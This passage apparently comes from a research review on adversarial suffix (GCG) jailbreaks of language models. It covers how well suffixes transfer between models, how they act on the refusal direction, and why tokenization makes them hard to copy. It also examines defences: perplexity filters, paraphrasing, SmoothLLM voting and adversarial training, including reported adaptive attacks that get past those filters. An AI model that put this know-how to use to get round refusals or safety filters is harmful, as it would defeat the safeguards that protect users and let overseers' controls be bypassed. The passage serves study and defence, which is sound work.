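The evidence that preference optimisation causes the resistance is weaker than the overall pattern suggests, because the 13 models differ in developer, training text and tokenizer as well as in final training. Meade and colleagues also confirmed that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, which they note had gone through preference optimisation too.

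The instructions given to the models may also have mattered. Meade and colleagues ran Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat with a message telling the model never to produce harmful content, but ran Vicuna and Guanaco with one that asked only for helpful and polite answers. So OpenChat, the main exception among models without preference optimisation, had a safety instruction. The instruction can't fully explain the results, because Gemma resisted the sequences without one, and the sequences worked on DistilLlama2 even though its training had included the same message.

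Another group's results also conflict with the claim that preference-optimised models are extremely hard to attack. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 81.2 per cent for a GCG suffix found on Starling and 74.5 per cent for suffixes found on several models at once. They used different requests and a different judge, and did not subtract the requests that Starling would have answered without a suffix, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. On this evidence, only Llama 2 was consistently difficult to attack. In the same tests, the suffixes found on several models succeeded on just 15.9 per cent of requests to Llama-2-7B.

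### How far the two studies disagree

Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the 2023 ones. When they used the original requests and scoring method, they got similar transfer rates on the four open models they checked. They also found that suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4. In both studies, suffixes transferred, but their success varied greatly from one target to another. A suffix that worked on some requests to a fine-tuned model also usually worked on many others, including, in the 2024 tests, requests on subjects that the search had never covered.

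The dispute is mainly about reliability. The 2023 paper reports what the best of a few suffixes can do, and Meade and colleagues report what a typical run of GCG will produce. They repeated one of the original experiments on a single model, with three suffixes for each model, and measured success on 100 new requests:

| Model | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues, best of three | Meade and colleagues, average |
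|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

The standard deviation was about 20 points on both models. The 84 per cent reported for Llama-2 in 2023 looks like a lucky find, or at least an unusually good one. If suffixes vary this much on the model they were found on, testing one or two of them on other models can't establish a typical rate of transfer.

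### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Neither study explains why some suffixes transfer and others do not. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) looks for an explanation in the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that tracks whether it will refuse. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in June 2026.

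Their use of "transfer" is broader than the one here. It covers a suffix found for one request that works on another request to the same model, and most of their evidence is of this kind. They used 100 harmful questions and ran GCG on each with 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Trying every suffix on the 99 questions it was not made for gave 990,000 combinations per model. (In the 2025 version, Vicuna and Llama-2 had only one suffix per question, so the figures below are from the revised text.)

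Let *h* be the model's activation vector at the end of the request, *h*′ the vector after adding the suffix, and r̂ the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues measured three things:

refusal activation of the request = h · r̂

push = h · r̂ − h′ · r̂

sideways shift = length of the part of (h′ − h) at right angles to r̂

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with r̂ = (1, 0), *h* = (5, 1) and *h*′ = (2, 5). The request has a refusal activation of 5. The suffix reduces this to 2, a push of 3, and raises the other number from 1 to 5, a sideways shift of 4.

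The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which combinations would succeed. Each coefficient in the table shows how much the logarithm of the odds of success changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the other measures stay at their averages. The last measure, similarity of meaning, compares the new request with the one used in the search. Its coefficients come from a second version of the statistical model, which included this measure.

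| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal activation of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21. For an otherwise average combination, that raises the chance of success from about 3 per cent to 39 per cent. On Llama-3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by about three, and the chance rises only from 0.14 to 0.41 per cent.

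Similarity of meaning between requests has much less effect. Its effect is largest on Llama-2, where an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 1.9, while the same increase in push multiplies them by 37. A suffix found for a request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about something else. This fits the earlier evidence that suffixes act on the last tokens before the reply, where the choice between answering and refusing may look similar whatever the subject.

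The other two measures are harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues considered refusal activation alone, it had a significant effect only on Vicuna. It became important on Qwen and Llama-2 once they also accounted for push. The two are connected by definition, because a request with a high refusal activation leaves more room for a suffix to reduce it, and this probably explains the change. The important quantity may be how much of the refusal direction remains after the push.

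Suffixes with a larger sideways shift were more successful on all four models. But when push was held constant, a larger sideways shift was associated with less success on Vicuna and Llama-2. Suffixes that change the activations a lot probably tend to do so in every direction, and on those two models only the movement away from refusal seems to help.

The three measures account for 69 per cent of the variation on Qwen but only 19 per cent on Llama-3.2. Much of the remaining variation on Llama-3.2 comes from differences between individual requests and suffixes that the measures don't capture.

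### Do the same measures predict transfer between models?

Ball and colleagues tested this on only one pair of small models. Suffixes found on Llama-3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama-3.2. From Llama-3.2 to Qwen, the pattern was much the same as within Qwen, with coefficients of 1.34 for push and −1.26 for refusal activation. In the other direction, there were so few successes that no measure had a significant effect.

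The suffixes that Meade and colleagues found on preference-optimised models did not transfer consistently to any other model, so their results don't generally support the idea that a suffix that works on a more resistant model is more likely to work on a weaker one. Resistance may still explain the difference, but one pair of models can't show whether the cause was resistance, size or something else.

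The statistical results are also only associations, so the researchers ran two experiments to test for causation. In the first, they had a model reword each request ten times and found that versions with a higher refusal activation were only slightly harder to attack. The correlation between the change in activation and the change in the attack's success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, which accounts for less than 1 per cent and about 3 per cent of the variation, respectively. Rewording a request also changes much besides its refusal activation.

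The second experiment added a reward for push or for sideways shift to GCG's loss. On Llama-3.2, a moderate reward for push raised successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations, or from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Successes rose steadily as the reward increased to that level, then fell below 552 when it became much larger. This regular pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence for sideways shift is much weaker. The best setting raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000, but each setting used only 100 suffixes on 20 requests, so one or two unusually good suffixes could account for the difference. In both cases, Ball and colleagues picked the best of six settings and did not confirm the result on new requests.

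Both experiments support the idea that pushing activations away from refusal makes a suffix work on more requests. But neither tested the improved suffixes on a second model, so they add no evidence about transfer between models beyond that from the single pair. A similar term in the loss did not consistently help in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on Gemma 3 12B, so the gains may not extend to larger models.

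### The first word of the target

Another experiment suggests which part of a suffix's effect is shared across models. Liu and colleagues found that the first token of the target, usually "Sure", is much harder for GCG to elicit than the tokens after it. After 100 steps on Llama-2-7B, the loss on that token was still above 10 with ordinary GCG, but close to zero when the search targeted only that token.

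Their two-stage method, DeGCG, therefore begins with that token alone. This first stage doesn't depend on the request, because "Sure" is a suitable opening for almost any answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether it depends on the model by running the first stage on one model and using the resulting suffix to start the second stage on another. For comparison, they also started the second stage from an ordinary GCG suffix produced in the same number of steps. The table gives success rates on 159 test requests to Llama-2-7B.

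| Model used for the first stage | Start from a first-token suffix | Start from an ordinary GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Starling | 29.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| OpenChat | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Llama-2 itself | 39.0% | not reported |

GCG without a borrowed suffix reached 19.5 per cent in the same total of 500 steps, so starting from a first-token suffix from any of the other models helped. The advantage of these suffixes over ordinary GCG suffixes is less clear, with 27 more successful requests for Starling but only three more for OpenChat.

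Starting from another model's suffix also helped less on models that were easier to attack. On Mistral, ordinary GCG already succeeded on 84.4 per cent of requests, and this method succeeded on between 78.6 and 86.8 per cent.

If the first token is the part that models share, that could help explain why long searches transfer worse. The search might first find a suffix that produces "Sure", which is useful on many models, and later fit the suffix to the rest of the target on the source model. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. DeGCG continues the search on the second model, which requires that model's gradients. Its results therefore show that a suffix from one model can be a good starting point on another, but not that it works there unchanged. A first-token suffix on its own had a low success rate even on the model it came from.

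### Current closed models

None of these studies gives a reliable rate of transfer to the closed chat models in use in 2026. The only closed chat models they tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2, all now outdated. Ball and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested only open models. The harmless garbled prompts that worked on Gemini Pro don't provide a current rate either, since that model is also outdated and the prompts had no refusal to overcome. There is no sound way to tell from the 2023 rates whether transfer to current models is higher or lower.

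Closed services are also hard to test properly. Zou and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working. A published suffix may fail today because the company has blocked that text. Meade and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis partly for this reason and partly because outsiders can't see the instructions and filters around the model. Some of Claude 2's resistance in 2023 may have come from such a filter. For many requests its chat interface returned nothing, apparently because the filter had rejected the message before the model could answer.

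## Why are they hard for people to check or copy?

People can rarely write a nonsense sequence, even though it is usually no longer than a sentence. They often change it by accident when they copy it, and they can't tell what it does by reading it. Each difficulty has a different cause.

### Writing one by hand

Someone writing a persuasive prompt knows what the words mean and how readers tend to respond to them, but no rule of language determines which fragment should replace "Produ" to make an answer about stars more likely. They can only find out by running the model, which GCG does about 256,000 times in a full search. A person testing one sequence every ten seconds would need about 30 days without a break to try that many.

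Even short searches are impractical by hand. Rakotonirina and colleagues limited theirs to 50 steps of 256 candidates, which would take a person about 36 hours per prompt. Their search on Pythia-1.4B used roughly 600 hours of GPU time and produced 2,473 working prompts, about one every 15 minutes.

A person using a chat service also gets much less feedback than a search program. If a swap raises the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the loss falls by 2.3, which the program can measure. The person would almost certainly see the same unhelpful reply before and after the swap.

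Millière's handmade blends of bird words are a partial exception, but a picture of any bird counted as a success, which is a much easier target than an exact sentence.

### How copying changes the tokens

A search produces a list of token numbers, but people copy the sequence as text, which may turn into different tokens when it is pasted elsewhere. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a model writes "no" and then "body" as separate tokens, which appear on the screen as "nobody". When someone pastes that word into another program, the tokenizer turns it into a single token.

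The merge rules below are invented, but they show how this happens. The tokenizer starts with single letters and applies each rule in order.

| Rule | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | n, o, b, o, d, y |
| Join n and o | no, b, o, d, y |
| Join b and o | no, bo, d, y |
| Join d and y | no, bo, dy |
| Join bo and dy | no, body |
| Join no and body | nobody |

The original list matches the second-to-last row, but the tokenizer then applies one more rule. As a result, the model receives one embedding instead of two, and every later token shifts one position earlier, even though no letter has changed.

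Sometimes re-tokenizing text moves the boundary between tokens without changing how many there are. For example, "H" and "AVING" can become "HAV" and "ING" (Dong and Qin, 2026, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*).

Tokens can also merge where two pieces of text meet. Suppose a request ends in "no" and the suffix begins with "body", with no space between them. Each piece passes a round-trip test on its own, but the tokens merge when the tokenizer encodes the whole message. The last token of a suffix can also merge with the chat markers after it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks on language models, therefore applies the round-trip test to the entire conversation.

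The characters themselves may change too. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, lists three causes:

- **Unicode normalisation** replaces one way of encoding a character with another. An "é", for example, can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent.
- **Unknown-token substitution** replaces a character that the tokenizer can't represent with a general marker.
- **Whitespace handling** can add or remove spaces. In many vocabularies, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one.

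These changes make little difference to most prose, but any of them can alter a nonsense sequence.

People introduce further errors. An English speaker may not know how to type the Cyrillic letters in the star-formation prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues quote the prompt, but at least one electronic copy of their paper is missing those letters and reads "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect".

The same paper prints a question mark wherever a character was hard to display. One prompt that made Pythia write "parents are going through a divorce" contains such a question mark, so nobody can reproduce the prompt from the printed page. Other prompts contain the marker for the end of a text, which the paper shows as an abbreviation. Typing the abbreviation would normally produce ordinary letters instead of the marker.

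### How often the round trip fails

Yan and Murawaki measured the problem in ordinary text written by three models. They generated 1,000 texts of each length, converted the tokens to text and back, and counted how many texts had at least one changed token.

| Model | 25 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (English) | 3.9% | 17.7% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Swallow-7B (Japanese) | 3.9% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
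| Qwen2.5-7B (Chinese) | 8.7% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 66.4% |

Only about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the tokens were affected, but the chance of at least one change grows with the length of the text. If each token had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of changing, a 200-token text would have a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Some mismatches disappear as the text continues. On Swallow and Qwen, more than 80 per cent of the tokens that caused a mismatch when they first appeared no longer did so by the end of the text. Many of these tokens held only part of a character, which later tokens completed.

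Dong and Qin found lower rates in four models' answers to arithmetic and school maths problems. The rate reached 5.2 per cent of answers for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B but never exceeded 0.4 per cent for the other three. At most 0.08 per cent of tokens differed in any setting. Separate tokens merged in 201 of the 274 altered stretches of text, as in "nobody", while a boundary moved in 65 and a token split in only eight.

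The rate is far higher for nonsense sequences. AdversariaLLM checked 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs and found that 56.4 per cent changed when converted to text and tokenized again. For a 20-token suffix, this would correspond to a risk of about 4 per cent per token. Models learn from tokenizer output, so they mostly write token sequences that the tokenizer would produce. GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the loss, without favouring neighbours that will stay separate.

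Most search programs therefore discard candidates that fail a round-trip test. The usual test covers only the suffix, and it rejected 54.7 per cent of the same candidates. If the stricter test also rejected all of these, about 4 per cent of the candidates that passed the usual test still could not have been entered as text. In some cases it was as high as 15 per cent. A researcher who fed token numbers straight into a model could report a success that no user could reproduce by typing.

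Ordinary prompts often still work when the same text is split into different tokens, as Zheng and colleagues showed, but not always. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that unusual splits made answers less reliable, much more so on some problems than on others. Nonsense sequences are probably more sensitive to the split, since changing one token usually stops them from working.

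### Repeating someone else's experiment

Even an exact copy of a suffix may work differently if the chat template around it changes, because a suffix acts largely through the template tokens. AdversariaLLM reports that some public versions of models have non-standard templates or incorrect end-of-turn markers. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same experiment can give the model different input on different days.

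Dong and Qin tested whether templated text stays the same after further processing, using a few cases they constructed. When they reapplied a template to a finished conversation, the text stayed the same in only two of six cases. When they rewrote a tool call in its standard format, the text changed in all nine attempts.

These details can change published results considerably. AdversariaLLM's corrections to token filtering, spacing and end-of-turn markers raised GCG's measured success rate by up to 28 per cent on some models, with the same weights, requests and search method. Some of the difference between two studies' results may therefore come from the software around the model.

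Identical input doesn't guarantee identical output either, because researchers often save time by processing prompts of different lengths together, which can change the calculation slightly. When a standard program did this on Llama-3.1-8B, only 19 per cent of replies matched those to the same prompts processed alone, compared over 256 tokens. With a corrected version, 71 per cent matched. The toolbox also saves the complete list of token numbers, including the template, at every step of a search, which avoids most copying errors.

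Other researchers need access to such a record, but some people who find working sequences withhold them to prevent misuse. For example, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) prints a placeholder instead of the suffix in a table of sample attacks. Zou and colleagues printed some of their suffixes. It is unclear how common withholding is.

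Without the original sequence, another team has to run the search again, and the new suffix may be much better or worse. Meade and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across suffixes from repeated runs, so a replication may fail just because of an unlucky search. Researchers could compromise by publishing sequences with harmless targets, which would let others check the method without giving them a working attack.

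### Reading one in a log

A reviewer who finds a nonsense sequence in a log can usually see that it is odd, but it is harder to tell what it does. For example, one of the harmless messages that Cherepanova and Zou found with GCG contains "what Road in" and "Minnesota", surrounded by brackets and unrelated fragments. A careful reader might guess that it concerns a road in Minnesota, but not that it makes Llama-2-7B write a particular sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis.

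Another message contains "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", along with the German word for "second". It was meant to make Vicuna-7B generate the claim that *Moskva* was the second and final studio album by the pop group Glukoza, but the output contained a different band's name. Both messages look broken, so a reader has no obvious way to tell that the one about Minnesota works and the one about *Moskva* doesn't.

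When a nonsense suffix follows a harmful request, a reviewer can still read the request and see what the user wanted. Gibberish is harder to judge when it stands alone or comes at the end of an innocent-looking web page or tool description.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people outside the research team tried to predict what a nonsense sequence would do. Rakotonirina and colleagues themselves marked the important tokens, after seeing the output. Ebrahimi and colleagues paid outside readers, but only to classify misspelled news articles. Cherepanova and Zou's collection would suit such a test, because it contains successful and failed messages of the same length. Researchers could ask volunteers to pick out the successful ones and guess the topic of each reply.

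### Why blocklists miss most variants

A blocklist rejects any message that contains a known sequence. This stops exact copies, but a searcher can often change a sequence without losing its effect.

In Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests, the median token had 15 working substitutes. Suppose a sequence has five tokens with 15 substitutes each. Every position then has 16 options, including the original token:

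number of variants = 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 16⁵ = 1,048,576

This assumes that the swaps are independent, so that a substitute works whatever the other four tokens are. That is doubtful because the researchers replaced only one token at a time, and two swaps that work separately may fail together. If no swaps could be combined, there would be just 76 versions, the original and 75 with a single change. The last token is also very hard to replace. If it were fixed and the other four were independent, there would be 65,536 versions. But the tests covered only 10,000 common tokens, so there may be other substitutes.

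Even if the true number were close to 76, a blocklist would still not be enough, because someone can rerun the search with a different random seed and get a new sequence. Blocking individual tokens would not help much either. Many of them are parts of ordinary words, and Melamed and colleagues' search worked about as well after they removed nearly half of Vicuna's vocabulary.

### Screening by perplexity

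If people can recognise gibberish but not interpret it, a program can at least recognise it for them. Jain and colleagues tested this soon after GCG appeared, using five open chat models that are long outdated. The suffixes they used had 20 tokens and came from a search on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

The first filter scores the whole prompt by its average loss per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and rejects the prompt if the score is above a cut-off. Jain and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest score of any request in a standard collection of harmful requests without suffixes. All of those requests therefore passed the filter, which is meant to detect unusual text rather than harmful content.

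This filter can miss a short run of gibberish in a long, readable prompt. For example, if 80 ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 each and 20 nonsense tokens have a loss of 10 each, the average is 4.4, which would pass a cut-off of 5. The second filter avoids this problem by scoring windows of ten tokens and rejecting the prompt if any window scores too high. In this example, a window of only nonsense tokens would score 10.

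The windowed filter caught every suffix on all five models. The whole-prompt filter did the same on four models and missed 1 per cent on ChatGLM-6B. The researchers measured false alarms with ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models.

| Model | False alarms, whole prompt | False alarms, windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
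| Guanaco-7B | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to reject about one harmless prompt in ten, and suggested giving flagged prompts further treatment instead. Nonsense suffixes are probably rare in ordinary use, so most flagged messages would be harmless. If one message in 10,000 contained a suffix, the windowed filter would flag roughly 890 messages to find it.

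They also had great difficulty finding suffixes that passed the filters and still worked. They took this as a sign that text might be easier to defend than images, but warned that better search methods could change that.

### Rewriting the input

Jain and colleagues also tried defences that changed the input before the model read it. In the first, GPT-3.5 paraphrased every prompt, which should keep the meaning of a normal request but lose the exact tokens of a suffix. In the second, the tokenizer randomly skipped 40 per cent of its merges, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Careless copying can also change how a prompt is split into tokens.

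| Success rate | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix, no defence | 79% | 96% |
| Suffix, prompt paraphrased | 5% | 33% |
| Suffix, prompt retokenised | 52% | 52% |
| No suffix, no defence | 5% | 31% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on these two models. It made little difference on Alpaca-7B, where the success rate fell from 96 to 88 per cent, because that model complied with 95 per cent of harmful requests even without the suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to harmless prompts by about 10 per cent, and by 15 per cent on Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also showed that someone with white-box access to the paraphrasing model could bypass the defence.

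Retokenising was less effective, but it is better evidence on copying because the suffix failed much more often when the same characters were split into different tokens. However, the experiment broke up far more tokens than converting them to text and back normally would, and it altered the request as well as the suffix. The success rate did not fall on Falcon, but that model too complied with most requests without a suffix. Retokenising harmful requests that had no suffix raised Vicuna's compliance from 6 to 11 per cent. The researchers suspected that refusal training had covered only text tokenised in the usual way.

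Their fourth defence was a simplified form of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Finding new suffixes throughout training would have taken too much computation, so they used harmful prompts written by people, paired them with refusals, and made them a fifth of the training examples. When they continued training Alpaca this way, its compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95 to 89 per cent, but its compliance when a suffix was added fell only from 96 to 95 per cent. In a second version, they also trained the model away from harmful answers, and it ended up repeating the same word or token. These results provide little evidence about adversarial training with real suffixes, because the training data didn't include any.

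### Counting pairs of tokens

A perplexity filter normally depends on a language model, which takes computing time and may itself be open to attack. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the model with a table of how often one token follows another. They built the table from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. The basic estimate is:

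p(second token | first token) = count of the pair / count of the first token

The researchers add one to the count of every possible pair, so that no pair has a probability of zero. In an invented example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, "of" occurs a million times and "stars" follows it 500 times. The probability of "stars" after "of" is 501 in 1,032,000, or about 1 in 2,060. A token that never follows "of" gets a probability of 1 in 1,032,000.

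The filter computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens, each containing seven pairs, and rejects a message if any window reaches 38,276. If three pairs in a window were new and the other four were like "of stars", the perplexity would be about 29,600 and the message would pass. With four new pairs, it would be about 71,900 and the message would fail. A message can therefore pass with a few odd pairs, such as those caused by a typing error. A reviewer can also see exactly which pairs led to a rejection, which is much harder with a neural network.

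Boreiko and colleagues set the cut-off of a perplexity filter so that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text would pass. The filter still stopped practically all suffixes from GCG and from a random-search method when those searches were not adapted to it. When they were, their average success rates across ten models, now dated, fell only from 28 to 24 per cent for GCG and from 89 to 82 per cent for random search. The researchers argue that earlier failures to evade perplexity filters had created a false sense of security. Their evidence is stronger than that of the earlier studies because they tested better searches on models with more safety training.

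With a stricter cut-off that only 95 per cent of ordinary text could pass, the best adapted search struggled to succeed on more than 25 per cent of requests to Llama-2-7B. But a service using that cut-off would have to reject or recheck about one ordinary text in 20.

### Harmless text that looks unusual

Requiring readable text makes the search harder because it rules out most token combinations. It also affects people whose writing the filter's source text doesn't cover well. Code is full of brackets and invented names, a foreign surname may break into rare fragments, and a hurried message may contain several misspellings. Boreiko and colleagues included code and forum posts in their table partly to cover more kinds of writing, but the collection was officially English only.

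They translated 300 test requests into other languages, and the filter rejected 0.3 per cent of them in English, 29.0 per cent in German, 37.7 per cent in French and 68.7 per cent in Finnish. They describe the filter as generalising well to different languages, but few German speakers would accept a service that rejected more than a quarter of their messages. The filter rejected only 1.0 per cent of the requests in Russian and none in Chinese or Korean. The tokenizer may split text in those scripts into small pieces that often occur together. If so, the filter might also be worse at detecting gibberish written in them.

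Gibberish may not always look as strange as it did in 2023. Even without a filter, the random search favoured more common pairs on Llama-3.1-8B than it had on Llama-2-7B. Some newer detectors are classifiers trained on examples of attacks, but Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that nonsense sequences can cause errors in these too.

The reply can be easier to check, because it is usually in ordinary language even when the prompt is not. Two members of Boreiko's team labelled 2,000 replies as harmful or harmless without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of safety tests, agreed with them 92 per cent of the time. It flagged 4 per cent of the replies they had labelled harmless and missed 18 per cent of those they had labelled harmful. LlamaGuard-7B, an older model built for the same purpose, missed 52 per cent of the harmful replies.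 Checking replies doesn't help with a poisoned passage in a search index, because the passage can reach the top of the results without the system writing anything.

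## Can models and the systems around them be made to resist?

Filtering and paraphrasing change only what reaches the model. Other defences send the model several altered copies of a message and compare its replies, or retrain the model so that fewer steering sequences can be found. Most of these defences did well in their designers' tests, but the results were usually weaker when other researchers tested them.

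### What makes a test fair

An attacker can study a defence once it is released and adapt the search to it. Testing a defence with suffixes from an undefended model misses this adaptation. Perplexity filters, for instance, looked nearly perfect until Boreiko and colleagues took the filter into account in their searches. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to get past defences against both jailbreaks and injected instructions.

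If an adapted search finds nothing, a better one might still succeed, as GCG did where ARCA had failed. A negative result is therefore informative only if the search was strong and had plenty of computing time.

### Voting over altered copies

Small changes usually break a nonsense sequence, so a system can make such changes itself before the model answers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomised smoothing for this purpose. The system makes several copies of a message and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a classifier labels each reply as harmful or not, and the system returns a reply from the larger group. It alters characters throughout the message because a nonsense sequence, if there is one, could be anywhere.

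Suppose each altered copy has a 0.7 chance of disabling the suffix, independently of the others. With five copies, the defence works if at least three of them disable it:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

With 11 copies, the chance rises to 0.92. But voting helps only if a single copy is more likely than not to disable the suffix. If that chance were 0.4, a majority vote among five copies would succeed with a probability of 0.32, which is worse than using one copy.

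Ties count as harmless, which makes even numbers of copies surprisingly effective. If the suffix has a 0.3 chance of surviving in each copy, an attack on two copies succeeds only if it survives in both, so the defence works with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

The independence assumption matters. If 70 per cent of suffixes always failed when altered and the other 30 per cent never did, each altered copy would still have a 0.7 chance, on average, of disabling the suffix, but extra copies would add no protection.

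Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that an attack fails exactly when at least *k* characters of its suffix have changed. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 5 per cent of the prompt changes eight characters, about half of them in the suffix. By their formula, the changes to a single copy of the prompt then disable the suffix with probability 0.99 if *k* is 2, but only about 0.50 if *k* is 5. Altering 10 per cent raises the probability for *k* = 5 to about 0.99.

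Real suffixes have no such sharp threshold, since changing one token can matter far more than changing another. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same defence.

In the 2023 tests without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 52 per cent of requests to Llama 2. With two copies and a tenth of the characters replaced, the rates fell to 13.9 per cent for Vicuna and 3.1 per cent for Llama 2. With more than six copies, both were below 1 per cent. The two-copy rates are higher than expected, given that replacing a tenth of the suffix's characters cut success below 1 per cent in a separate test. This may be partly due to how the judge classified replies. When the researchers altered many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count that reply as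 a jailbreak.

They also adapted GCG to the defence and found it did no better than the ordinary version. Later results are more mixed. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared SmoothLLM with their own defence. SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate from 71 to 2 per cent on Vicuna-13B and from 28 to 10 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. A random-search method still succeeded against SmoothLLM on 69 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 80 per cent to Qwen, although Robey and colleagues had reported rates near zero for the same method. The two teams used different settings and judges, which may explain part of the gap.

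### The cost of voting

Ten copies require ten calls to the model for every message, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues note that GCG needs about 256,000 calls to find one suffix, while their defence typically needs at most 20. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but 256,000 divided by 20 is 12,800, or about four orders of magnitude. The comparison also favours the defence, because an attacker can reuse a universal suffix, while the service must make the extra calls for every message.

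Altering the text also makes it harder for the model to understand. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent for Llama 2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent for Vicuna. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing and Vicuna about a fifth.

The researchers describe a variant in which the model answers the original message if at least one copy gets a harmless reply. This removed the loss of quality on an instruction-following test. But under the rule as described, the model would often answer an attack with its suffix intact, so the published description probably leaves out a step.

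*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the embeddings of several copies of the prompt and chooses each token at the start of the reply by majority vote. This method needs no separate judge and does not change the prompt's characters, but the model still has to process every copy.

### Training on fresh attacks

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself resistant, but Jain and colleagues had found that doing it with real suffixes took too much computation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called R2D2 that needs less. It keeps a pool of nonsense sequences and improves them by a few GCG steps at a time as the model changes, instead of starting each search from scratch.

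The training aims to lower the probability of the compliant opening that GCG searches for, raise the probability of a refusal, and keep the model useful by also training it on ordinary conversations. In the original tests, GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A few months later, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested R2D2 alongside a new defence, described below. The first three columns of the table show results for versions of Mistral-7B, and the last two for Llama-3-8B. All these models are now outdated.

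| Measure | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal training | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR, prompts written by a language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Average over all ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
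| MT-Bench chat score, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack used in its training, but was much weaker against readable prompts written by another model. It also complied with 16.5 per cent of plain harmful requests, more than twice its rate when a gibberish GCG suffix was added. It had probably learned, at least in part, to treat gibberish as a cue to refuse.

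The R2D2 model's chat score was well below that of the standard Mistral model. Some of this gap may come from the rest of its training, which used only examples of good answers.

### Training the internal activations

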